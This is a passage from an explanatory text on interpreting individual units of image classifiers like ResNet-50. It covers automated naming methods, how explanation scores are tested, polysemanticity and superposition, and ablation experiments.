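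The method can find names for things that none of the photographs show. Using a collection of small pictures without dogs, it correctly named 46 of 118 dog-breed outputs. It labeled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours.

The final layer's outputs are easy to name because training forces each one to correspond to a named category. For 500 randomly chosen units, people judged the names a good match 65.5% of the time on average. The method uses one mean activation per photograph and ignores where the unit is active, which makes simple patterns in early layers harder to name. A single word may also fail to describe what a unit responds to. For unit 483 of a ResNet-18, apparently the same unit as in the formula above, Oikarinen and Weng report that their method gives the name "kayaking" and Network Dissection gives "water".

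Other researchers have models write a description instead of choosing from a list. In 2022 Hernandez and colleagues collected people's descriptions of the images that most activate certain units, then trained a network, MILAN, to describe new units. A later method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses existing models and needs no new training. Free text can convey more than a single word can, but it is often vague. In the comparison by Oikarinen and Weng, one version of MILAN gave the description "vehicles" to a unit that responds to buses.

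### Searching all units at once

A list of 22,720 names is still a lot to read, and someone checking a classifier usually has a specific question, such as whether any unit responds to watermarks. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemanticLens, which makes the units searchable.

For each unit, the program takes the photographs that activate it most and crops away the parts that contributed little to the activation. CLIP or a similar model turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the unit. About 30 photographs per unit are enough for a stable average on ImageNet. The same model also turns a typed query into a list of numbers. The program measures each unit's similarity to the query, subtracts its similarity to an empty query, and returns the units with the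 highest scores.

The same lists have other uses. The program can give a unit the closest name from a set, or no name if none is close enough. To compare two networks, it matches each unit in the first with the most similar unit in the second and averages the similarities. To audit a classifier, a user writes down which concepts it should use and which would be misleading, and the program sorts the units into valid, spurious and unexpected ones. Dreyer and colleagues audited a classifier this way for melanoma, a cancer for which doctors have an established checklist of warning signs.

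The unexpected units may be the most useful result, since a search finds only what someone thought to look for. But the audit still starts from each unit's top photographs. If half show skiing and half show dogs, their average may not be close to either. The list also omits anything a unit does at lower activations.

### How much of a unit's effect the top images cover

Two years after CLIP-Dissect, its inventors measured how much this omission matters. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the units of ResNet-50 one at a time, setting each unit's activations to zero, and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each of the 50,000 validation photographs. The effect $I(x)$ on a photograph $x$ combines the two changes. They then sorted the photographs by the unit's activation and calculated what share of the total effect came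 from the top fraction $\beta$:

$$TI(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I(x)|}.$$

If every photograph mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the effect. The averages were as follows:

| Photographs included | First convolution | conv2_x | conv3_x | conv4_x | conv5_x | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
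| Top 100 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN names a unit using the 15 photographs that activate it most, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. Those photographs account for 0.26% and 1.5% of the unit's effect, respectively. A photograph in the top 100 contributes about eight times as much as an average one, but 100 photographs are too few to account for much of the total.

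The measure may exaggerate the problem somewhat. It adds up absolute values, so thousands of tiny changes in error add to the total even if none of them alters the network's answer. But the top photographs would have to be far more important than the measure indicates to justify ignoring the others.

### Describing a unit as a weighted sum

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, had dealt with lower activations by dividing a unit's range into several parts and finding a formula for each. With five parts and three concepts per formula, that makes 15 concepts for one unit, which Oikarinen and Weng consider too hard to understand. They use a weighted sum of concepts instead:

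$$s(x) = w_1\, P(c_1 \mid x) + w_2\, P(c_2 \mid x) + \dots$$

Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that photograph $x$ shows concept $c$, and $s(x)$ is the predicted activation. The probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A program fits the weights on 70% of the photographs. It adds one concept at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would hardly improve the prediction. Fitting takes about four seconds per unit, or roughly a day for all of ResNet-50.

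Older methods name unit 136 in conv5_x after snow and skiing, because photographs of these produce its highest activations. But the unit also responds, less strongly, to dogs and similar animals. Suppose its description were 3 × skiing + 1 × dog. A photograph with probabilities of 0.9 for skiing and 0.1 for dog would get a predicted activation of 2.8, and one with probabilities of 0 and 0.9 would get 0.9. The description would thus cover both concepts and how strongly the unit responds to each. Unit 140 is simpler and responds to different kinds of birds at different activation levels.

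Oikarinen and Weng scored descriptions by how well they predict activations on 10,000 photographs that the program had not used to find them. Researchers first used this method, called simulation, on language models. A separate SigLIP model reads the description and predicts the unit's activation for each photograph. One score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. The other, the ablation score, measures how much the network's error changes when the predicted activations replace the real ones. A score of 1 means the error does not change, and 0 means the predictions are no better than using the unit's average activation for every photograph.

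These are the averages for the last stage of ResNet-50:

| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Weighted sum, concepts from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.073 |

The best method doubles CLIP-Dissect's correlation and more than triples its ablation score, but its descriptions are still far from complete. Its correlation of 0.377 corresponds to about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation, and its ablation score of 0.073 means that the description is only 7% closer to the real unit than a constant is.

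Oikarinen and Weng give three possible reasons for the low scores: the units have no simple description, the descriptions could be better, or the model that reads them makes mistakes. They think the first explains much of the problem. Their experiment can't separate the three, but scores rose from 0.187 to 0.377 within two years only because the same units were given better descriptions, so poor descriptions were part of the earlier problem.

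### Testing the tests

A high score is weak evidence for a name if a wrong name would have scored just as well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) checks 18 scoring methods for this problem. It starts with an example of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds only to pets.

| Name | Share of activating pictures that fit the name | Share of fitting pictures that activate the unit | IoU |
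|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first share, known as recall, gives "animal" a perfect score although it is too general. The second, precision, gives "dog" and "cat" perfect scores although they are too specific. Only the IoU ranks "pet" above the other three.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks of a scoring method, both using units whose correct concept is known. In the first, they deleted half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a name that is too specific. In the second, they added wrong labels at random until the number of labels doubled, which imitates a name that is too general. A scoring method passes if the score drops noticeably for more than 90% of units in both checks.

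Only five measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, and the F1 score and AUPRC, which are standard for rare categories. Most of the others failed because concepts are typically rare. If one photograph in 10,000 shows the concept, doubling the number of photographs labelled with it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.99%.

Recall never dropped when wrong labels were added, yet researchers measure recall when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether a name fits. The 71% for Network Dissection and the 65.5% for CLIP-Dissect both come from this kind of test, so they may include many names that are too general. Oikarinen and colleagues class the two-choice task from the study of nine networks as close to a measure called AUC, which also often fails to detect overly general names. This fits the earlier worry that a participant in that task could mistake a feather unit for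 a bird unit and still answer correctly.

Passing both checks is a minimum requirement. A measure that passes can detect two kinds of bad name, but a name can still score poorly on it. IoU passes, for example, yet Network Dissection accepts names with an IoU of 0.05. Cosine similarity also passes, but Oikarinen and colleagues have reservations about it because its results depend heavily on the unit's average activation. In a further test on units whose correct names were known, correlation was best at ranking correct names above wrong ones.

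If a name correlates highly with a unit's activation on new photographs, it predicts when the unit is active, at least for photographs like those in the test. It may fail on kinds of pictures the test left out, such as ball pits in dining rooms. The correlation also doesn't show how earlier layers produce the activation or whether the network's answers depend on it.

A low correlation is harder to interpret. The name "skiing" would predict unit 136 poorly because it leaves out the dogs, but a unit that responds to one thing nobody has a word for could get the same low score.

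## Why one unit responds to several unrelated things

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in GoogLeNet that responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Visualizations of the unit show eyes and whiskers as well as shiny car fronts, so it is not detecting some subtle shape that cats and cars share. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more unrelated features, and monosemantic if it responds to only one.

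*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) had already described such units. The image synthesized for one of them was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub, and units like it often produced the same hybrid regardless of the starting image. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea back to that paper, but uses the word "polysemantic" only when the features are unrelated. By that definition, the conv5_x unit in ResNet-50 that responds to skiing and, less strongly, to dogs is probably polysemantic, while a unit that responds to restaurant fronts and laid tables is not, because the two are related.

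Whether two things are unrelated is a judgment about what counts as one feature. If "cat face or car front" counts as a single feature, the GoogLeNet unit is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) prefer to define a feature as a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own unit. Under this definition, cats and cars are two features if larger networks have separate units for them. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is slightly circular, and it is hard to apply to ResNet-50 without training much larger networks.

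### Five features in two units

Elhage and colleagues' explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has units by giving them overlapping directions. They demonstrated it in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list $x$ of feature values, each of which is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number of units $h$ and then tries to recover it:

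$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top} h + b).$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared difference between $x$ and $x'$, with more weight on features the researchers declared important.

With five features and two units, the number of features the network stored depended on how rarely they were active. When all five were usually active, it stored only the two most important, one per unit. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

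A network can represent five features, such as snout, wheel, leaf, brick and water, with two units by giving each feature its own direction. To read a feature back, the network multiplies each unit's activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds the products. If only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the read-out for any feature is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active feature's direction.

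| Feature | Direction | Unit A | Unit B | Read-out with only a snout | Read-out with a snout and a leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snout | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Wheel | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Leaf | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Brick | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Water | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When the input contains only a snout, the wheel and water read-outs are still 0.31 each. Adding a bias of −0.31 to all three read-outs brings those two to zero and lowers the snout read-out from 1 to 0.69. The ReLU then sets any negative values to zero.

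The same steps fail when a snout and a leaf appear together. Their read-outs are both 0.19, which the bias pushes below zero, so the network detects neither and instead outputs 0.31 for a wheel. No other way of reading the two units would help, because a snout and a leaf together give activations of 0.19 and 0.59, the same as a lone wheel with a value of 0.62.

Neighbouring features don't have this problem. When a snout and a wheel appear together, they raise each other's read-outs to 1.31, the bias brings both down to 1.00, and the other three read-outs stay at zero. So the read-outs are correct for five of the ten possible pairs.

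How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If there are five features and each is active in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, 33% of inputs have one active feature, 7% have two and fewer than 1% have more. If each is active in half of the inputs, 81% of inputs have at least two active features.

Both units in this example are polysemantic. Unit B is positive for wheels and leaves, and unit A for snouts, wheels and water. But the inputs that activate unit A most would nearly all contain snouts, because a snout contributes 1.00 and a wheel only 0.31, so someone who looked only at the top nine inputs would call it a snout unit.

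The two units in the example can be negative, so the sign of unit A can distinguish a snout from a brick. Features that share units in a ResNet can't use opposite signs this way, because the ReLU removes negative values.

### When sharing a unit pays

Without the final ReLU, the toy network never benefits from storing more features than it has units. Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result to show that its error is then roughly

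$$L \sim \sum_i I_i \big(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, (w_i \cdot w_j)^2,$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Storing a feature shrinks the first sum, but every overlap with another feature adds to the second. A ReLU changes the second sum. As long as only one feature is active, a negative overlap costs nothing, and a negative bias can turn a small positive overlap into a negative one.

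The smallest case is two features sharing one unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, analyzes this case for features that are 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The unit's activation is 1 for one feature and −1 for the other. If both features are active, they cancel and the network misses both, which gives an expected squared error of $2p^2$. Reserving the unit for one feature and ignoring the other gives an error of $p$. For $p = 0.1$, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it. Sharing gives the lower error whenever $p$ is below one half.

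In toy networks, Elhage and colleagues varied how rare the features were and how important an extra feature was. The networks switched abruptly between dropping the extra feature, having it share a unit with another feature, and giving it a unit of its own.

A related model, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis and colleagues, 2022), describes the division in terms of how much of a dimension each feature gets:

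$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others gets 1 dimension, and each corner of the pentagon gets 2/5 of one. The total cannot exceed the number of units. In this model, the most important features get a whole dimension and the least important get nothing. Those in between share dimensions, but only if enough of their variation comes from rare, large values. A feature that is 1 or −1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 meets that condition if $p$ is below one third.

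### From two units to 2,048

The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 output units, so at most 2,048 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but an enormous number can be nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$ in size, compared with 0.31 and −0.81 for the pentagon. Even among a million random directions, the largest cosine between any two would be only about 0.16.

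Carefully arranged directions would overlap only slightly less than random ones. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of $d(d-m)/m$ for the sum of all squared overlaps between $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions. The pentagon, with five directions in two dimensions, reaches its limit of 7.5. For 20,480 features in 2,048 units, the limit corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.021, compared with 0.022 for random directions.

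The tighter limit is on how many features can be active at once. If $k$ features are active with a value of 1 and their directions are random, the read-out for an absent feature is typically about $\sqrt{k/2048}$. This noise is 0.07 for 10 active features, 0.22 for 100 and 0.70 for 1,000. A bias and a ReLU can easily remove the noise from 10 features, but the noise from 1,000 is comparable in size to the signal.

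The number of units a layer needs also depends on how the features are recovered from its activations. According to Shi and colleagues, if a single fixed set of weights must recover every combination of $k$ active features, the number of units needed grows nearly in proportion to $k^2$. If a program instead searches for the smallest set of features that would explain the activations, the number grows only in proportion to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of active features would therefore require about four times as many units with fixed weights, but about twice as many with the search.

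The next convolution in a ResNet has fixed weights and can't run a search, so the stricter figure fits it better. That figure is still too strict, because a ReLU follows the convolution and a classifier doesn't have to get every combination of features right.

Mathematicians are still working out how much superposition can reduce error, even in the toy networks. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) analysed a version with no bias and with a power such as $t^3$ in place of the ReLU. With $d$ units and features active with probability $p$, storing one feature per unit removes an amount of error proportional to $pd$. With the power $t^3$, superposition removes up to $pd^3$. But the proof assumes more than $d^3$ features, and its upper and lower limits agree only if $p$ is below roughly $1/d^3$, which for 2,048 units is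 about one in 8.6 billion. The size of the reduction is still unknown for features as common as wheels or leaves.

None of this shows that ResNet-50 uses superposition. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in their toy networks and could look up each feature's direction, but the features and their directions are unknown in a trained classifier. They consider it very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

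### Polysemantic units by accident

ResNet-50's last stage has twice as many units as there are categories, so the categories alone would not force one unit to represent several of them. The network presumably also needs features for parts, textures and backgrounds, and nobody knows how many. If there are fewer useful features than units, a shortage of units cannot explain why some units are polysemantic.

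Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, suggest a cause that can operate even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. Training starts from random weights, so one unit may by chance respond slightly more than any other to both dogs and airplanes. If something in the training also favours having few active units, each feature becomes concentrated on the unit that responded to it most strongly at the start. This unit then ends up with both features while others remain unused.

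In their toy network, the expected number of shared units follows from a short calculation. With $n$ features and $m$ units there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features, and two given features favour the same unit with probability $1/m$. In half of these cases their weights on the unit have opposite signs, so the final ReLU keeps them apart and nothing pushes either away. (If the signs are the same, the features interfere and training moves one of them to another unit.) The expected number is therefore

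$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

For 256 features, the formula predicts about 64 shared units when there are 256 units in total, and about 4 when there are 4,096. The networks that Lecomte and colleagues trained followed the formula closely.

The result depends partly on every training input containing exactly one feature. If two features that share a unit with opposite signs occurred together, they would cancel and the network would detect neither, so training would tend to separate them. Dogs and airplanes could still share a unit this way in a real classifier because they rarely appear at the same position in a photograph, but fur and snouts are unlikely to because they often appear together.

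The toy network's training also included an explicit penalty on activations, which standard ResNet training doesn't. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the units can have a similar effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists noise from dropout, which switches off random units during training, among the possible causes of redundant representations and polysemantic units. Dropout can't explain them in the original ResNets, because He and colleagues didn't use it.

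Superposition and accident can occur in the same network, and finding polysemantic units does not show which is responsible. Even two features in perpendicular directions produce two polysemantic units if each direction lies halfway between the units. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between features and by whether a single procedure can recover all of them. If researchers could recover more features from the last stage of ResNet-50 than its 2,048 units, superposition would have to be part of the explanation.

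Widening a layer could also test these explanations. By the formula above, doubling the number of units should halve the number of accidental mixtures. Under superposition, a wider layer could store features that the narrower one had dropped, so features could still share units. The automated scores for 835 networks fit neither prediction neatly, since relatively wide layers had somewhat clearer units but larger networks did not.

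A more practical test is to remove the mixtures and measure how much accuracy the network loses. If the mixtures are accidents, a better starting point or a different penalty in training should separate them with no loss of accuracy. If the layer has too little room to keep them apart, separating them without widening the layer should make the network a worse classifier. Lecomte and colleagues call for measurements of this trade-off.

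One ResNet-50's units were easiest to interpret after the first round of training and became harder to interpret as its accuracy rose. This hints that units become mixed because the network keeps representing more features as it trains, since mixtures that come from the random starting weights should be there early on. But the same pattern would appear if the units were becoming more complicated detectors, as Zimmermann and colleagues suspect.

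### Units and random directions

Both explanations assume that a unit is a natural thing to examine, which is not obvious. Any set of perpendicular directions describes a layer's activations equally well. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single units in the higher layers with those that most strongly activated random combinations of units. They found no difference and concluded that the layer as a whole, rather than its individual units, carries the meaning.

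If recognizable concepts appeared in most directions, searching for the meaning of unit 136 would be no more sensible than searching for the meaning of a random mixture of 2,048 units. Bau and colleagues designed an experiment to decide between this claim and the claim that training lines up concepts with units. When they replaced a layer's units with random directions, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, which is evidence against the first claim.

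The layer was the last convolutional layer, with 256 units, of an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes. The researchers applied a random rotation to its activations, which preserves all lengths and angles, and counted detectors among the 256 new directions. They also tried partial rotations, and the count fell further the more they rotated.

The rotation loses no information. A later layer could undo it and compute exactly the same answers, so we can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its units are interpretable.

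We might expect individual units to be special because ReLU acts on each one separately. For example, ReLU turns two units with the values 3 and −3 into 3 and 0. If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, we get 4.24 and 0, which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives 3 and −3 again. Rotating a layer before its ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, even if we rotate it back afterward. Elhage and colleagues call the units of such a layer a privileged basis, meaning that the network's design encourages features to line up with individual units, though they may not.

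A ResNet applies a ReLU after every addition, so the running sum that passes along its shortcuts also has these special directions, unlike the running sum in a language model.

The two experiments probably conflict because they measured different things. The 2013 work relied on people's impressions of a few top images, and people can see a theme in those even if the direction matches no concept. A random combination can also have coherent top images if they come from a few extremely active units. A match with Network Dissection's outlined regions is much less likely to happen by chance.

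Bau and colleagues' result is the more convincing, but it covers only one layer of an AlexNet and a limited vocabulary of concepts. It also shows only that units match concepts better than random directions do. Directions chosen more carefully, such as those a sparse autoencoder finds, might match concepts better than units do.

### Scoring ResNet-50's units for mixtures

The toy networks can't show how many of ResNet-50's units are polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure this in conv4_x and conv5_x. For each unit, their program takes these steps:

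1. It finds the 50 patches of photographs that activate the unit most. The photographs come from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures, enlarged to 224 × 224 pixels.
2. CLIP turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and a clustering program sorts the lists into two to five groups.
3. The score $S$ measures how well separated the groups are.
4. The score $Q$ measures how closely the groups follow the category labels of the photographs.
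5. The score $D$ measures how clearly each group matches one phrase. It is the similarity of the best phrase minus that of the second best, averaged over the groups.

$S$ is the average of a score computed for each patch. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, where $a$ is the patch's average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. For example, a patch with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$ scores 0.6.

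Each score could be high by chance, so the program also calculates it for 20 randomized versions of the data. It subtracts their mean $\mu$ from the real score, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$ and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a unit that does no better than chance. For $S$,

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S - \mu)/\sigma}}.$$

The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three converted scores.

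The median unit in conv5_x scored higher than three quarters of the units in conv4_x. One high-scoring unit's patches were split almost evenly between column-like structures and foliage, while a lower-scoring unit responded consistently to dogs' faces. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemantic units are more common in deeper layers.

The randomization for $S$ can't work as they describe it. The program applies a random rotation $R$ to the 50 lists of numbers and clusters them again. But for any two lists $z_i$ and $z_j$,

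$$(R z_i) \cdot (R z_j) = z_i \cdot z_j,$$

so two patches with a similarity of 0.8 before the rotation still have a similarity of 0.8 after it. All distances stay the same, and so do the groups, apart from small differences due to the clustering program's random starting points. The "randomized" score is the real score again, and $\hat S$ should come out at about 0.5 for every unit.

Gupta and Kumar report the opposite. They use AUROC to measure how well each score separates real units from randomized ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. $\hat S$ alone should get about 0.5, yet their table gives 1.000 for conv5_x and 0.960 for conv4_x. Either their program did something other than what the paper describes, or the numbers are wrong. They note that rotations preserve distances, but later explain the near-perfect result by saying that rotations destroy the geometric structure.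 They also give two values for the complete index in conv5_x, 0.599 in the text and 0.987 in the table.

The randomizations for $Q$ and $D$ do change the data, but neither score measures whether a unit's features are unrelated. A unit that responds to beagles and foxhounds could get a high $Q$, because the two groups have different labels. Two groups that both clearly match the word "dog" could get a high $D$, because the program never compares the phrases of different groups.

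$Q$ could also rise with depth because deeper units respond to features that fewer categories share. Gupta and Kumar themselves say that the top units in conv4_x respond to things like fur and stripes, which appear in many categories, and those in conv5_x to things like dogs' faces and car wheels. Groups of patches would then match the category labels more closely in conv5_x even if its units were no more mixed than those in conv4_x.

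The rankings of individual units are also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated with the original at only 0.42, and using 10 gave a correlation of 0.21. Replacing CLIP's text encoder gave $D$ scores that correlated with the old ones at 0.21.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring units by pasting patches into photographs. Covering the most active spot with a patch from the same group raised the unit's activation, and covering it with one from the unit's other group lowered it. They count this as support for the groups. But both groups consist of patches that activate the unit about as strongly as anything in the collection, so a patch from either should keep a polysemantic unit active. The pasted patch's surroundings may also affect the activation, in which case the test is weak evidence of what the unit responds to.

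The index is therefore weak evidence that ResNet-50 has more polysemantic units in its last stage, and it doesn't show how many. To fix the $S$ score without collecting new data, the program could stop rotating a unit's 50 lists and instead cluster 50 random points drawn from a single smooth cloud with the same average and spread as the lists. A unit that responds to one thing should then score about the same as its cloud, and one that responds to cats and cars should score higher.

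## How much a single unit matters to the classifier's answer

A description of what activates a unit leaves open what the classifier does with the activation. In one place in ResNet-50, the answer is exact. The last layer computes the score for category $c$ as a weighted sum, so a final unit $k$ with the average activation $a_k$ and the weight $w_{ck}$ contributes $w_{ck}\,a_k$ to it. These contributions and the constant $b_c$ add up to the whole score, with nothing left over. Suppose there were only three final units and both constants were zero:

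| Unit | Average activation | Weight for goldfish | Weight for tench | Contribution to goldfish | Contribution to tench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| C | 1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Score | | | | 5.0 | 3.8 |

The classifier's answer is "goldfish", by a margin of 1.2. Without unit A, the scores would be 2.0 for goldfish and 3.4 for tench, and the answer would change to "tench". Unit B adds a lot to the goldfish score but even more to the tench score, so removing it would widen the goldfish's lead to 1.5. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so a unit's contribution to a single score can be misleading.

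This calculation doesn't work for units one block earlier, because a ReLU comes between them and the scores. Suppose a final unit has a weight of 1 for goldfish and computes $\max(0, u - v)$, where $u$ arrives along the shortcut and the block's convolutions subtract $v$. With $u = 4$ and $v = 3$, the final unit adds 1 to the goldfish score. Switching off $u$ lowers the score by 1, and switching off $v$ raises it by 3. Switching off both lowers it by 1, although the separate effects add up to a rise of 2. In another photograph, where $u$ is still 4 but $v$ is 0, switching off $u$ would lower the score by 4. So $u$ has no fixed weight in the answer, and researchers have to measure its effect by experiment.

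### Switching units off

The usual experiment is ablation, which means holding a unit at a fixed value in a trained network and measuring how the answers change. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less damage to networks trained on CIFAR-10 than setting them to their average activations. They therefore used zero in their other experiments.

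Setting a unit to zero can alter its activation in fewer photographs than setting it to its average, although the average may seem the more neutral choice. If a unit's activation is 5 in one photograph out of ten and zero in the rest, setting it to zero changes its activation in only a tenth of the photographs, while setting it to its average of 0.5 changes it in all of them.

In a ResNet, an experimenter also has to choose where to switch off a channel. Suppose a channel enters a block at 3 and the block adds −1, so it leaves at 2. Setting the channel to zero after the addition also removes what all the earlier blocks put into it. Setting only the block's addition to zero raises the channel's final value from 2 to 3.

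### Units that prefer one category

An obvious guess is that the most important units are those that respond mainly to one category. Morcos and colleagues measured this preference with a selectivity index. They averaged each unit's activation over all photographs of each category, and then calculated

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest of these averages and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean of all the others. A unit that averages 6 for beagles and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one category and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them.

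Morcos and colleagues switched units off one at a time. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing others. The researchers concluded that methods which focus on highly selective units may be misleading.

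They caution that they measured selectivity for categories, not for features such as wheels, though the index does capture some features. A unit that detects wheels would score 0.92 if its average activation were 6 in each of 40 vehicle categories and zero in the other 960. An edge detector would score near zero, even though it is one of the easiest units to understand.

How much a network depends on single units also varies with its training. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on shuffled labels, so that they could only memorize the training photographs. As units were removed, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Networks with batch normalization withstood removals better than those without it, and their units were less selective. ResNets use batch normalization, which may help explain why removing one unit from a ResNet usually does little.

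### Damage to particular categories

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that overall accuracy doesn't show most of what a unit does. They took an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of places and removed a unit that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

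These numbers are compatible because overall accuracy is the average over all categories. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 categories lowers the average by 0.06 points. The overall drop of 0.2 points corresponds to a total loss of about 73 points across the categories, more than half of it in youth hostels and bedrooms.

For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on some category by over 10 percentage points. The largest drop was about 50 points. Picking the worst-hit category exaggerates the effect a little, because the largest of 365 random fluctuations will always look like damage. But each category had 200 test photographs, so a 50-point drop means about 100 more mistakes, far too many to be chance.

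Zhou and colleagues also compared units with random directions. To remove a random direction, they rotated a layer's activations, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero and rotated everything back. In both AlexNet and the last stage of a ResNet-18, removing a unit lowered accuracy on the worst-hit category more than removing a random direction did. Overall accuracy also fell more, but the difference was tiny. This is better evidence that units are worth studying than a match with a list of concepts, because it measures how much the network's answers depend on them.

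Experiments confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its effect on overall accuracy, but removing more selective units did more damage to the category each affected most. How well a unit matches the concepts from Network Dissection can help predict which category that will be. Using these matches, a simple program picked the right category out of 365 for 38.7% of the units in two networks it had not been trained on, well above chance.

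### Removing groups of units

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that recognizes 365 kinds of places. They ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts. The top four respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

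| Units removed | Telling ski resorts from other places | Accuracy over all 365 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives equal weight to ski resorts and to everything else, so a program that always answered "not a ski resort" would score 50%. Removing 20 units therefore destroyed nearly all of the network's ability to recognize ski resorts, while keeping only those 20 preserved most of it. On average across all 365 categories, removing a category's 20 most important units lowered this accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

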